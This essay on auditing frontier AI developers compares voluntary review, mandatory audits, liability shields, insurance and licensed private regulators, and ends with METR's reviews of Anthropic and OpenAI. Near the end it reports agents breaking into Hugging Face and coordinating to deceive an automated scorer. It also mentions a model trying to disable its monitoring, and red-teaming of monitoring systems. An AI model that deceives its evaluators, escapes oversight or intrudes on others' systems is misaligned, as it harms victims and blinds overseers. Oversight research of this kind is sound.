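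Braithwaite's fieldwork partly supported both sides. He met managers who cared only about profit, but he also saw nursing homes agree to expensive improvements in places where inspectors never took anyone to court. Some managers said they agreed because it was the law, and others because the inspector had convinced them it was best for the residents. Often the same person had both motives, and which one prevailed depended on the situation.

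Ayres and Braithwaite rejected any policy that relies only on persuasion or only on punishment. If a regulator only persuades, companies that want money will exploit it. If it starts with punishment, it insults managers who take pride in behaving responsibly, and they stop trying. Companies also teach one another to resist by finding loopholes, which the state then closes with ever more specific rules. Inspectors then check for simple, visible violations and neglect deeper faults. This could easily happen to AI audits, since the technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules for it.

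They recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which the regulator begins by cooperating, turns tough when the company cheats, and forgives the company when it behaves again. The political scientist Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if both cooperate. Scholz found that cooperation lasts only if companies care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up a quick gain, and only if suitable sanctions are available.

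Whether a developer cooperates can depend on how much it values future years. Suppose it would gain $10 million this year by starting to evade its audits, then lose $3 million in every later year because the regulator supervised it more strictly. If the company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the later losses are worth $27 million today, so it cooperates. If it expects the race for better AI to end soon and values next year's dollar at 50 cents, the later losses are worth only $3 million, so it evades. A regulator may therefore find it harder to win cooperation from a frontier developer than from a nursing home that expects to be in business for decades.

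Ayres and Braithwaite arranged regulators' responses in a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the base, where inspectors try to persuade the company to comply. If persuasion fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil fine, then prosecute, then suspend the company's licence, and finally revoke it permanently. Each step is available only if the one below has failed, and regulators can move back down if the company reforms.

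The steps matter because a regulator with a single drastic power often can't use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency that can punish a television station only by taking it off the air. The public would not accept this for a minor offence, so the station has little to fear. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if its only power were to withdraw a model that millions of people use at work.

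### Coercion behind the persuasion

Persuasion works at the base of the pyramid partly because companies know about the sanctions at the top, so the pyramid does not support purely voluntary review, even though it has regulators spend most of their time talking. Braithwaite argues in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that a regulator without severe sanctions will find it harder to rely on persuasion or to leave companies to regulate themselves. He puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when he describes the compliance that a pyramid with severe sanctions produces.

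Braithwaite and his colleagues classified 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. One cluster, which he called the "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, for example, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, and Braithwaite concedes that his data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency may also leave its powers unused because it is timid or because the industry has captured it.

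Ayres and Braithwaite also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if they believed the authorities would punish the dishonest 5 per cent. These are one administrator's impressions of a wartime economy, and the percentages can't be carried over to half a dozen AI developers. His reasoning is still plausible for them, because a developer that would gladly be open with auditors has less reason to be if it sees a rival hide things and go unpunished.

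The findings about information come closest to supporting the acceptance view. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors learn much more when they are friendly than when they act like tough law enforcers. In American and Australian nursing homes, a staff member gave the team a useful tip during nearly every inspection. If auditors of AI companies got such tips, they would hear about the experimental model that Plainfield never mentions.

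However, fear was also partly responsible for these tips. Employees told inspectors about other people's offences partly because they thought it was right, and partly because they expected the agency to go easier on those who helped. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that nobody would have this second reason to help an agency that never punishes anyone. So employees were more candid when the agency could punish, even though coercion is supposed to be unable to produce candour.

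None of this fully answers the argument based on the developer's superior knowledge. A regulator can't respond to cheating with tougher enforcement if it doesn't know that the company has cheated, and nobody notices when Plainfield cheats. The pyramid makes detection more likely by making insiders more willing to talk, but its upper levels are useless if nobody talks.

### Developers that wanted review to stay voluntary

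Some people have concluded that review should remain cooperative, a common position in the industry's comments to NTIA in 2023. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough on issues such as testing before release. The Developers Alliance, a trade group, wanted accountability measures to be voluntary and companies to assess their own risks. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, opposed uniform requirements for outside assessments, and the technology lobby TechNet called mandatory audits premature.

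Their reasons concerned cost and the state of the science more than candour. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which might trouble a small business but not a frontier developer. Several respondents said that accepted standards did not exist yet. This is a sensible reason to wait, but it applies just as much to voluntary audits. A trade group for human resources executives came closer to the acceptance view when it warned that compulsory audits might deepen mistrust.

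The industry was not unanimous. NTIA lists Anthropic among those who recommended compulsory testing of models that might have dangerous capabilities, and the research centre GovAI wanted outside audits before and after release. The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC distrusted any scheme that "hinges on voluntary compliance". NTIA itself supported requiring independent evaluations where warranted and thought the costs were manageable.

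Two years later the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, offered a better argument for leaving the choice to developers. It suggested that developers may engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, given the model, its use and the assessor's qualifications. The developer does know more about these things than anyone else. But a company is not the best judge of what it has overlooked, so if it alone decides what outsiders examine, it may exclude areas where it has missed problems.

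By late 2026, the largest developers had mostly stopped defending purely voluntary review. OpenAI first supported only parts of the FRONTIER Act but now backs the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). President Trump is now the most prominent defender of voluntary arrangements. He has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

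Developers still want a say in how outsiders review them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about its models, which suggests that the company sees them more as a supplement to its own work than as a check on it. OpenAI wants to keep confidential information out of reports, though it told Reuters that evaluators may disclose when it has made major redactions. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them until they have established a working relationship.

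Anthropic's distinction reasonably applies the idea that openness depends on trust. The company worries about trade secrets, and it has more reason to trust people who have already kept them. But this means that evaluators earn their freedom by satisfying the company they are evaluating.

### Critics who think companies control the review

Others agree that current review depends on developers' goodwill, and conclude that this makes it hollow. When OpenAI announced its four outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones objected that in many cases the company could approve the members of the research teams and choose which of its staff they spoke to. It argued that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones has a stake in this dispute because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright,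 but its criticism rests on terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced themselves.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar criticism of the evaluators. He argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that assess AI, have close ties to the industry through their donors and staff. The head of one member organisation, for example, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Former insiders are also the most likely to know what to ask, so excluding them would make evaluators more independent but probably less competent.

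In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked all frontier companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. As safeguards, they wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, and they ruled out any payment that depends on the findings and any evaluation organisation that a frontier company owns or that does other significant business with one.

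Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's more detailed standard has large gaps. He imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. He fears that he would lose the job and any future invitation to evaluate if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one. Bak-Coleman says that the standard's check on employment misses pending job offers, and that the standard cannot address the hope of future access.

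The hope of future access is a harder problem than job offers, which a rule could easily ban. It also reverses who holds the threat in tit-for-tat regulation, where a company behaves because the regulator can punish it later. In a voluntary review, the company can decline to renew the contract, while the evaluator can only complain in public and lose its access. This can affect even an honest evaluator, which may believe that keeping its access and being tactful will do more good than one harsh report.

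Even a fully independent evaluator might achieve little. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

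The critics' evidence shows that developers can consent to review without accepting it. A developer that believed it ought to meet an outside standard would have no reason, apart from genuine security concerns, to choose which employees speak for it. So perhaps nobody has yet tried review with developers' full acceptance. But if companies that volunteer under heavy public pressure do not accept review in this sense, waiting for acceptance could take a very long time.

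### Acceptance after enforcement

Developers may also come to accept review after a law requires it. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that publicly condemning wrongdoing helps to form people's consciences as well as frightening them. A company that must prepare for an audit every year hires people to do it, and after a while some of them will think that a company without proper records is badly run. OpenAI's change of mind since 2023 also suggests that acceptance can follow outside pressure, although in that case the pressure came from a scandal and politics, because there was no federal audit law to enforce.

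Defenders of the acceptance view can reply that enforcement sometimes has the opposite effect, citing the organised resistance that Ayres and Braithwaite described. They can add that if acceptance takes a few years to develop, audits will be poor during those years, which may matter most in AI. Both replies are fair reasons to enforce the law well, but they do not show that a legislature should wait until developers are willing, because the law may make them willing.

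Voluntary review also has a selection problem. Careless developers have more to hide than careful ones and so more reason to refuse auditors, who may end up spending their time on the companies that need them least. OpenAI is a partial counterexample, since it signed its agreements after its agents had broken into another company. Forcing a careless developer to take part might still be useful, even if it cooperates as little as possible. An auditor who receives only the documents on a list may still discover that the company keeps its model on a badly guarded server.

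The strongest objection to the acceptance view is that particular employees, rather than companies, cooperate with auditors. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a nursing home's head of nursing take an inspector aside to explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair. The manager then showed the inspector the fault and the files that documented it, so the inspection worked without head office's acceptance.

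But a company can make such help risky for employees. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

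A legislature could respond by forbidding retaliation and letting auditors choose whom to interview in private. This would secure some of the candour that, according to the acceptance view, the law cannot secure, even if managers didn't change their opinion of audits. It would work best in a large department, where a tip could have come from many people. If only four engineers at Plainfield know about the experimental model, its managers can easily work out who told the auditor.

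## The view that incentives or outsiders can take the place of acceptance

This view falls between the other two. Its supporters agree that an order alone is not enough, because a reviewer needs people who know the company to volunteer information. But they don't think the developer's managers have to believe in the review. A reward may persuade managers to be candid, or the help may come from people they can't fully control, such as employees, customers and the victims of accidents. A head of nursing, for example, might show an inspector a fault that head office refused to repair.

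No proposed substitute for developers' acceptance is equally good at getting reviewers appointed, getting them information, getting their findings published and changing developers' conduct, though some substitutes fill gaps that others leave.

### Protection from lawsuits

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever carelessly caused it, and AI developers can't yet predict how courts will apply it to them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes using this uncertainty as an incentive. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them every year. Joining would be voluntary, but nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

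Ball thinks this is fair because AI resembles electricity or the telephone. People who lose money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, though a power company is liable if its badly maintained line starts a fire. Tort law also asks whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and he sees no clear limit to what a company should foresee when it sells intelligence.

Developers will accept the offer and appoint an auditor only if the protection is worth more to them than the audit costs. Suppose certification would cost a developer $15 million, including repairs. It would join if it expected to lose $40 million a year to misuse claims, but not if it expected to lose only $5 million. Developers may not have much to fear from current American law. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, they are liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that plaintiffs can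 prove would have prevented the harm. The offer therefore works better if developers already fear the courts, much as friendly inspectors learn more when their agency can punish.

Protection from lawsuits is also a weak incentive to guard against the worst risks. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a developer worth $1 trillion loses no more by causing $5 trillion of damage than by causing $1 trillion. Protection against the extra $4 trillion is worth nothing to it. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reaches a similar conclusion based on the stakes for the public. It accepts optional verification for everyday risks, such as unreliable business agents, but calls catastrophic risks "too consequential to leave optional".

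Ball's scheme gives developers some reason to be candid, because a developer that was deceitful, reckless or grossly negligent would lose the protection. But Plainfield, which answers truthfully but narrowly, might keep it. Ball also wants the private bodies to look at whole companies, including models for internal use, yet the protection would cover only harm from what customers do, not from a developer's own use of its models. If Plainfield's experimental model escaped and defrauded people, they could sue Plainfield even if it had a certificate.

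Legislatures have so far offered less than Ball wants. The law firm Pillsbury described California's SB 813, as first proposed, as a "certification shield" against certain civil claims. Under the version that became law in September 2026, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the phrase unclear but expects courts may count an audit in a company's favour. A company might reasonably decline such an audit if it could get the same results privately, without creating a document for plaintiffs to read.

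### Insurers, government buyers and investors

Insurers or investors could push AI companies to hire auditors, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A company that wants insurance usually has to let the insurer examine what it would be insuring. An insurer that dislikes what it finds can raise the price, refuse to sell, or require the company to fix problems as a condition of coverage. Insurers can therefore obtain information and change a developer's conduct without legal power over it.

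An insurer may even care more about safety than its customer does. A blog post from LawAI uses fire insurance as an example. When a homeowner makes a house fire-resistant, the neighbouring houses become safer too, but the neighbours don't pay for the work. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money on all the houses, so it has more reason than the homeowner to want the improvement. An insurer with many AI customers might similarly find it worthwhile to fund safety research that no single customer would.

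Voluntary insurance fails mainly at appointment, because a rich developer can do without a policy, and at publication, because insurers have little reason to tell the public or rival insurers what they found.

Governments can also, as customers, make an independent audit and a published report conditions of sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies write audit requirements into their contracts, with especially strong ones for health and defence, and require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. But these terms bind only developers that want government contracts, and a buyer naturally asks about the product it is buying. Plainfield could pass an audit of the model it sells to hospitals without anyone mentioning its experimental model. A ministry that already relies on a developer's model may also find it hard to end the contract.

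Investors can ask about the whole company. Mondaq advises them to check whether a company has commissioned an audit, what the auditor found and how the company responded. Directors who would refuse to answer a campaign group will often answer an investor who is about to put several billion dollars into the company. However, investors keep the answers private, and they lose money only from harms that reduce the company's value. They may also want an early release more than anyone else does.

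Ball thinks reputation could strengthen all these incentives. Frontier developers want to automate work for companies in regulated industries, and he suggests that a certificate those companies trust may matter more to developers than an ordinary government fine. This seems plausible for a developer that sells mostly to banks, but less so for one whose users are students.

### Licensed regulators that developers choose

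In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose making review compulsory but letting each developer choose its reviewer. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which their scheme would regulate. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them. To get a licence, a regulator would have to show that its methods meet the government's goals. Companies would have to buy a licensed regulator's services, but could switch if they found one that was cheaper or more efficient.

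Their example for frontier AI concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would repeatedly check the companies' performance and make the standard more specific as the science improved.

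The scheme's best answer to Plainfield is to collect data automatically. Hadfield and Clark imagine a regulator of self-driving cars that receives data directly from the vehicles and uses machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour. A regulator of frontier developers might similarly receive automatic records of what AI agents do inside the company. Plainfield's managers would then have less chance to choose what to disclose, though they could still try to keep a system off the monitored network. Hadfield and Clark also expect engineers to leave technology companies and start regulatory ones, bringing an insider's sense of what to ask.

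In this scheme, the law secures the appointment, and a regulator could change a company's conduct by imposing requirements and, with government authorisation, collecting fines. Publication would depend on the licence's terms. Companies' cooperation would still matter. Hadfield and Clark worry that politicians may start dictating details after an accident, making companies less willing to cooperate with private regulators whose power looked temporary.

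They also admit that two or three companies can't support a competitive market of regulators. Defenders of a legal mandate like the small number of frontier developers because it makes enforcement easier, but it also weakens a regulatory market. The scheme is appealing partly because a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and with only half a dozen frontier developers, this would save little work.

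Ball cites this proposal as one of his main inspirations, but his own scheme is voluntary. He tries to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator by making their legal protection depend on the regulator keeping its licence. Suppose companies A and B both choose a regulator known to be lax, and a poorly supervised model from B causes a major harm. The commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and A then loses its legal protection too. A therefore has a reason to choose a stricter regulator.

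Ball calls revoking a regulator's licence a blunt instrument and intends the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt for an industry of this size. If one regulator certifies three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would punish most of the industry for one company's failure. Developers would know that the commission might hesitate to do that.

### Review without the developer's consent

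Some reviewers need no appointment, because anyone with an account can test a public AI product and publish the results. The developer can't edit the report, and bad publicity may make the developer fix the fault. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) discusses how to design a whole system of third-party audits. Such a system has to protect testers, because a developer could close a critic's account or threaten to sue over a breach of its terms of use.

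Brundage and colleagues therefore want lawmakers and developers to create safe harbours, rules that shield researchers from such retaliation when they test in good faith and follow established practice. These would protect the tester, whereas Ball's safe harbour protects the developer. Without them, outside testing continues only while the developer tolerates it, so it still depends on consent. Models that anyone can download are an exception, since the developer can't take back the copies.

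Even a protected tester sees only the finished product. Brundage and colleagues explain that outsiders can seldom tell from public information the exact conditions under which a developer ran its own tests, whether the results apply more widely, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad ones. They also point out that a model can do harm without being released. An outsider can't log in to Plainfield's experimental model, so even a skilled tester won't discover it.

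Employees can see such models. Brundage told Fortune that the AI company employees who gave money to his institute "know where the bodies are buried". California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists protections for frontier AI whistleblowers among the provisions of Connecticut's new AI law.

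These laws make employees a possible source of information for every reviewer, including one the developer dislikes. But the laws may not cover the small details reviewers need. An engineer who tells an auditor that the monitoring records are a mess, or that a colleague knows more about an incident, is not obviously reporting a serious risk. Employees also have to recognise a danger before they can report it, and those who work on one part of a system may not know what the others are doing. Disclosure is a good way to find new areas to review, but auditors still need access to confirm what employees tell them.

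Victims are a third source. They can examine what happened to their own systems without asking the developer, as Hugging Face could after OpenAI's agents broke in. They can also sue, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, which an outside tester can't do. The solar installer Wolf River Electric sued Google for $110 million, claiming that inaccurate search results lost it $24 million in sales in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

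However, courts do not reliably make information public. Ball notes that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so judges and juries establish the facts in very few of them. His proposal would reduce the number further, because people harmed by the misuse of a certified developer's model could no longer sue the developer in tort. A legislature that adopted it would gain annual audits but lose some of the information that plaintiffs bring out.

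Victims also learn about a danger only once it has hurt them, so nobody outside the company will investigate a near miss, such as a model that tried and failed to disable its monitoring. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly address this gap by requiring large developers to document their assessment of catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, as Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Outsiders can then question these assessments, although the developers still write them.

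### Paying for a lenient reviewer

The most common objection to letting developers choose their reviewer is that they will choose a lenient one. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, compares licensed AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities paid the agencies for ratings and could switch to a competitor, which pressured the agencies to rate generously. An auditor that hopes for repeat business from a developer has a similar reason to be lenient. Competition among reviewers makes the problem worse, because developers can shop around until one passes them.

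The danger is greater for small auditors. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Laws can ban the most blatant payment arrangements. SB 813, for instance, forbids payment that depends on the result, but still lets the company under review pay for the review.

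Supporters of private regulators have anticipated this problem. Hadfield and Clark discuss the rating agencies, along with weak official oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes, and conclude that the government must be able to revoke a lenient regulator's licence. They add that regulators will watch one another, since each loses customers to a competitor that cheats. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to supervise the auditors, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verification, calls OpenAI's proposal the weakest of three because developers would hire their own auditor without the licensing and conflict-of-interest rules Fathom wants.

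Weil doubts that licensing solves the problem. To catch a lenient auditor, officials must be able to second-guess its technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful companies. If the government had such officials, he argues, it would have much less reason to delegate the work to private auditors. The objection is strong but slightly overstated, because officials who couldn't test every model might still be able to retest a few and compare their results with the auditor's.

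### Mandatory insurance

Weil would give the job to insurers instead. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and their insurers would have to pay for the harm they caused. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged a dangerous company too little, and would lose the customer to a competing insurer if it charged too much. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an auditor, but they would answer to an employer that loses money if they are wrong. Unlike under Ball's scheme, the developer would keep its full liability.

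Weil draws support from the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which others cite as a model for AI auditors. The laboratory began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks that works because a toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it. A rogue AI agent is more likely to harm someone who never bought it, so customers won't demand strict tests. He prefers the example of American car insurers, who have to pay when their customers injure others and who fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

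Under this plan, the insurance requirement would ensure that a reviewer is appointed, because a developer could not legally operate without a policy. The insurer would get information by charging more for whatever it couldn't understand, which Weil describes as a tax on opacity. Suppose an insurer would charge $100 million a year for a well-documented developer and $160 million for one that, like Plainfield, answers every question narrowly. Plainfield's narrow answers would cost it $60 million a year, so it might start volunteering facts even if its opinion of the review stayed the same. The insurer could change a developer's conduct by requiring repairs. Weil also wants the law to make insurers publicly disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones.

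Unlike a regulator that fines concealment, an insurer can charge a developer more for missing information without knowing what that information is. But the insurer has to notice that something is missing. If Plainfield's records leave out the experimental model and still look complete, Plainfield pays the lower premium.

### What insurers can know

Insurers currently lack the knowledge that Weil's plan requires. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they can't see which models their customers use, how customers govern them, or whether the controls customers describe exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security, so insurers could price risk but not control it. This happened even though insurers' own money was at stake throughout. Weil accepts that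 having to pay for losses is necessary but not sufficient for good verification.

CSIS is referring to the many businesses that use AI. An insurer covering only a few frontier developers could afford to send specialists to each, as insurers have long done to inspect boilers. But it would first have to find those specialists. Fortune (2026) argues that frontier AI is difficult to insure today because insurers have no trusted third party to evaluate catastrophic risks, and expects independent verification to make such a market possible. If so, insurance can't replace independent auditors, because insurers would need them before they could set a price. Weil partly agrees, since he expects insurers to draw on existing evaluators.

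Insurers can cover a new risk without much data on past losses. Weil points out that they covered satellite launches before anyone had a record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They need a price they are willing to offer, which can be high where the evidence is thin, and some prefer not to offer one. Tech Policy Press, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, and that another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". If no insurer would cover frontier developers at a price the developers could afford, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. Weil is content for high premiums to slow a dangerous company down, but a legislature might lower the required coverage instead.

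A government could also run the insurance itself. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster programme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would be based on effective compute, which measures the computing used and adjusts for better methods. Officials could calculate it without relying on developers to be candid about how their models behave, but for the same reason they would learn little from it about whether a model is safe.

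Insurers would be more independent than auditors in one respect, since leniency costs them money. But the developer would still choose and pay its insurer, and with so few developers, each customer would be valuable. If losses were frequent and moderate, a lenient insurer would soon lose money on claims. But an insurer could collect premiums for decades against a catastrophe that may never happen, and if it did happen, the damage would exceed the insurer's assets. Weil concedes that for such risks the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants the government to oversee these risks directly, which would require the same expert officials whose absence led him to object to licensing auditors.

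His best reply is that many precautions, such as better containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, both reduce ordinary claims and make a catastrophe less likely. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of failures that could lead to either. This holds for agents that break into computers, but less well for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because such a model may cause no small losses before a catastrophe.

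Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after an accident at any reactor. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) predicts that developers would then monitor one another, and perhaps insure one another through a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms do. Rivals know better than any insurer which questions Plainfield would want to avoid, but they would also want to see its trade secrets. Ball also warns that sharing information directly could break antitrust law. An independent evaluator working for the mutual could examine the secrets and tell the other members only how much extra Plainfield should pay.

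## What reviewers have learned with developers' consent

Since 2025 several frontier developers have let outsiders test unreleased models, read internal records and question staff. These reviews partly support the claim that a reviewer can learn only what the developer lets it learn. Any review by contract is limited almost entirely to the material the developer hands over, but invited reviewers have still published unfavourable verdicts and found faults that the developer had missed. In several cases, though, they learned much more than they were free to publish.

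### The access an audit needs

Brundage and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They argued, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. Stating an audit's level helps readers judge how much confidence it deserves, since a company could otherwise use the word "audit" for both two days of interviews and a year of monitoring.

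Access to the model also varies in depth. With black-box access, an evaluator types questions and reads the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access may add the model's raw chain of thought (the working notes it writes before answering) or a version without safeguards. White-box access includes the weights and the internal calculations. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to break into a power station's network. A black-box tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking the answer. A tester who can switch the filter off will find out, and one with the weights can retrain the model slightly to see whether hidden knowledge emerges. White-box access combined with full documentation probably allows the most accurate assessment of risk, and accuracy matters most when a release depends on the result.

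Developers have good reason to be careful with such access. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that stored a frontier model's weights would attract more determined attackers.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can prepare its model for them. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments. Technical safeguards can therefore resolve part of what looks like a dispute about trust.

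### Unfavourable findings by invited reviewers

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models since October 2025. The first review concerned sabotage, the danger that a model secretly works against the people who use it. METR considered material that Anthropic kept private as well as the evidence in its public report, which included capability tests, a trial alignment audit and the behaviour of models already in use. METR also had its own estimates of the length of tasks that several Claude models could complete. But Anthropic had written the argument and chosen most of the evidence, and METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

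METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The first was an unredacted version dated 11 February, and the second was a revision dated 3 March. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and promised a further update if Anthropic's public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion. Publishing both reviews is a useful precaution, because readers who see only a reviewer's last opinion can't tell whether the company repaired its argument or persuaded the reviewer without repairing it.

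The May 2026 review was openly negative. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the risks from automated research were low enough, based partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people's confidence in their answers to such surveys doesn't match how often they are right.

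Anthropic had invited this reviewer and given it information, and the reviewer publicly judged Anthropic's reasoning inadequate. So consent does not guarantee a favourable review. It may make one more likely, but a single organisation's reviews can't show how often other reviewers withhold criticism.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* relied partly on non-public evidence, some of which Anthropic had shared during other projects. Because METR had worked with the company before, it knew more than this review alone would have taught it. But METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of its report, so readers learned only that METR found the published argument weak, not whether Anthropic had good grounds for the omission.

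Reviewers can also find problems that the developer did not know about and so could not have disclosed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR found more in a similar exercise at OpenAI that summer. In both cases the developer chose which systems METR could attack but could not control what it would find. These findings are the best evidence against the claim that a reviewer learns only what the developer lets it learn.

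### The option to leave without telling anyone

METR's largest voluntary review involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on all four.

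The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor changes in response to comments. In some earlier arrangements, METR had needed the company's approval to publish certain evaluations, so it was clearly more independent this time.

METR also described the concessions it had made, which let any company leave the exercise without public notice at any point before it approved non-public information for the report. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked METR's findings and withdrawn. The report could therefore describe only companies that were content to stay, and these may well be safer than those that would leave.

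The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR needed a fairly strong reason to contest a redaction, and mentioned one only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A careful author might do that with a weak claim about anyone, but METR also said that its wish to keep good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions, and readers can't tell which motive explains an omission. METR also tried to avoid drawing attention to differences between the companies, though a customer or regulator might want to know about these most.

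### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the best-documented outside review after an accident. OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. They expected to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

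The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could deceive it. Outsiders could not have reconstructed this from Hugging Face's records alone, because the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts.

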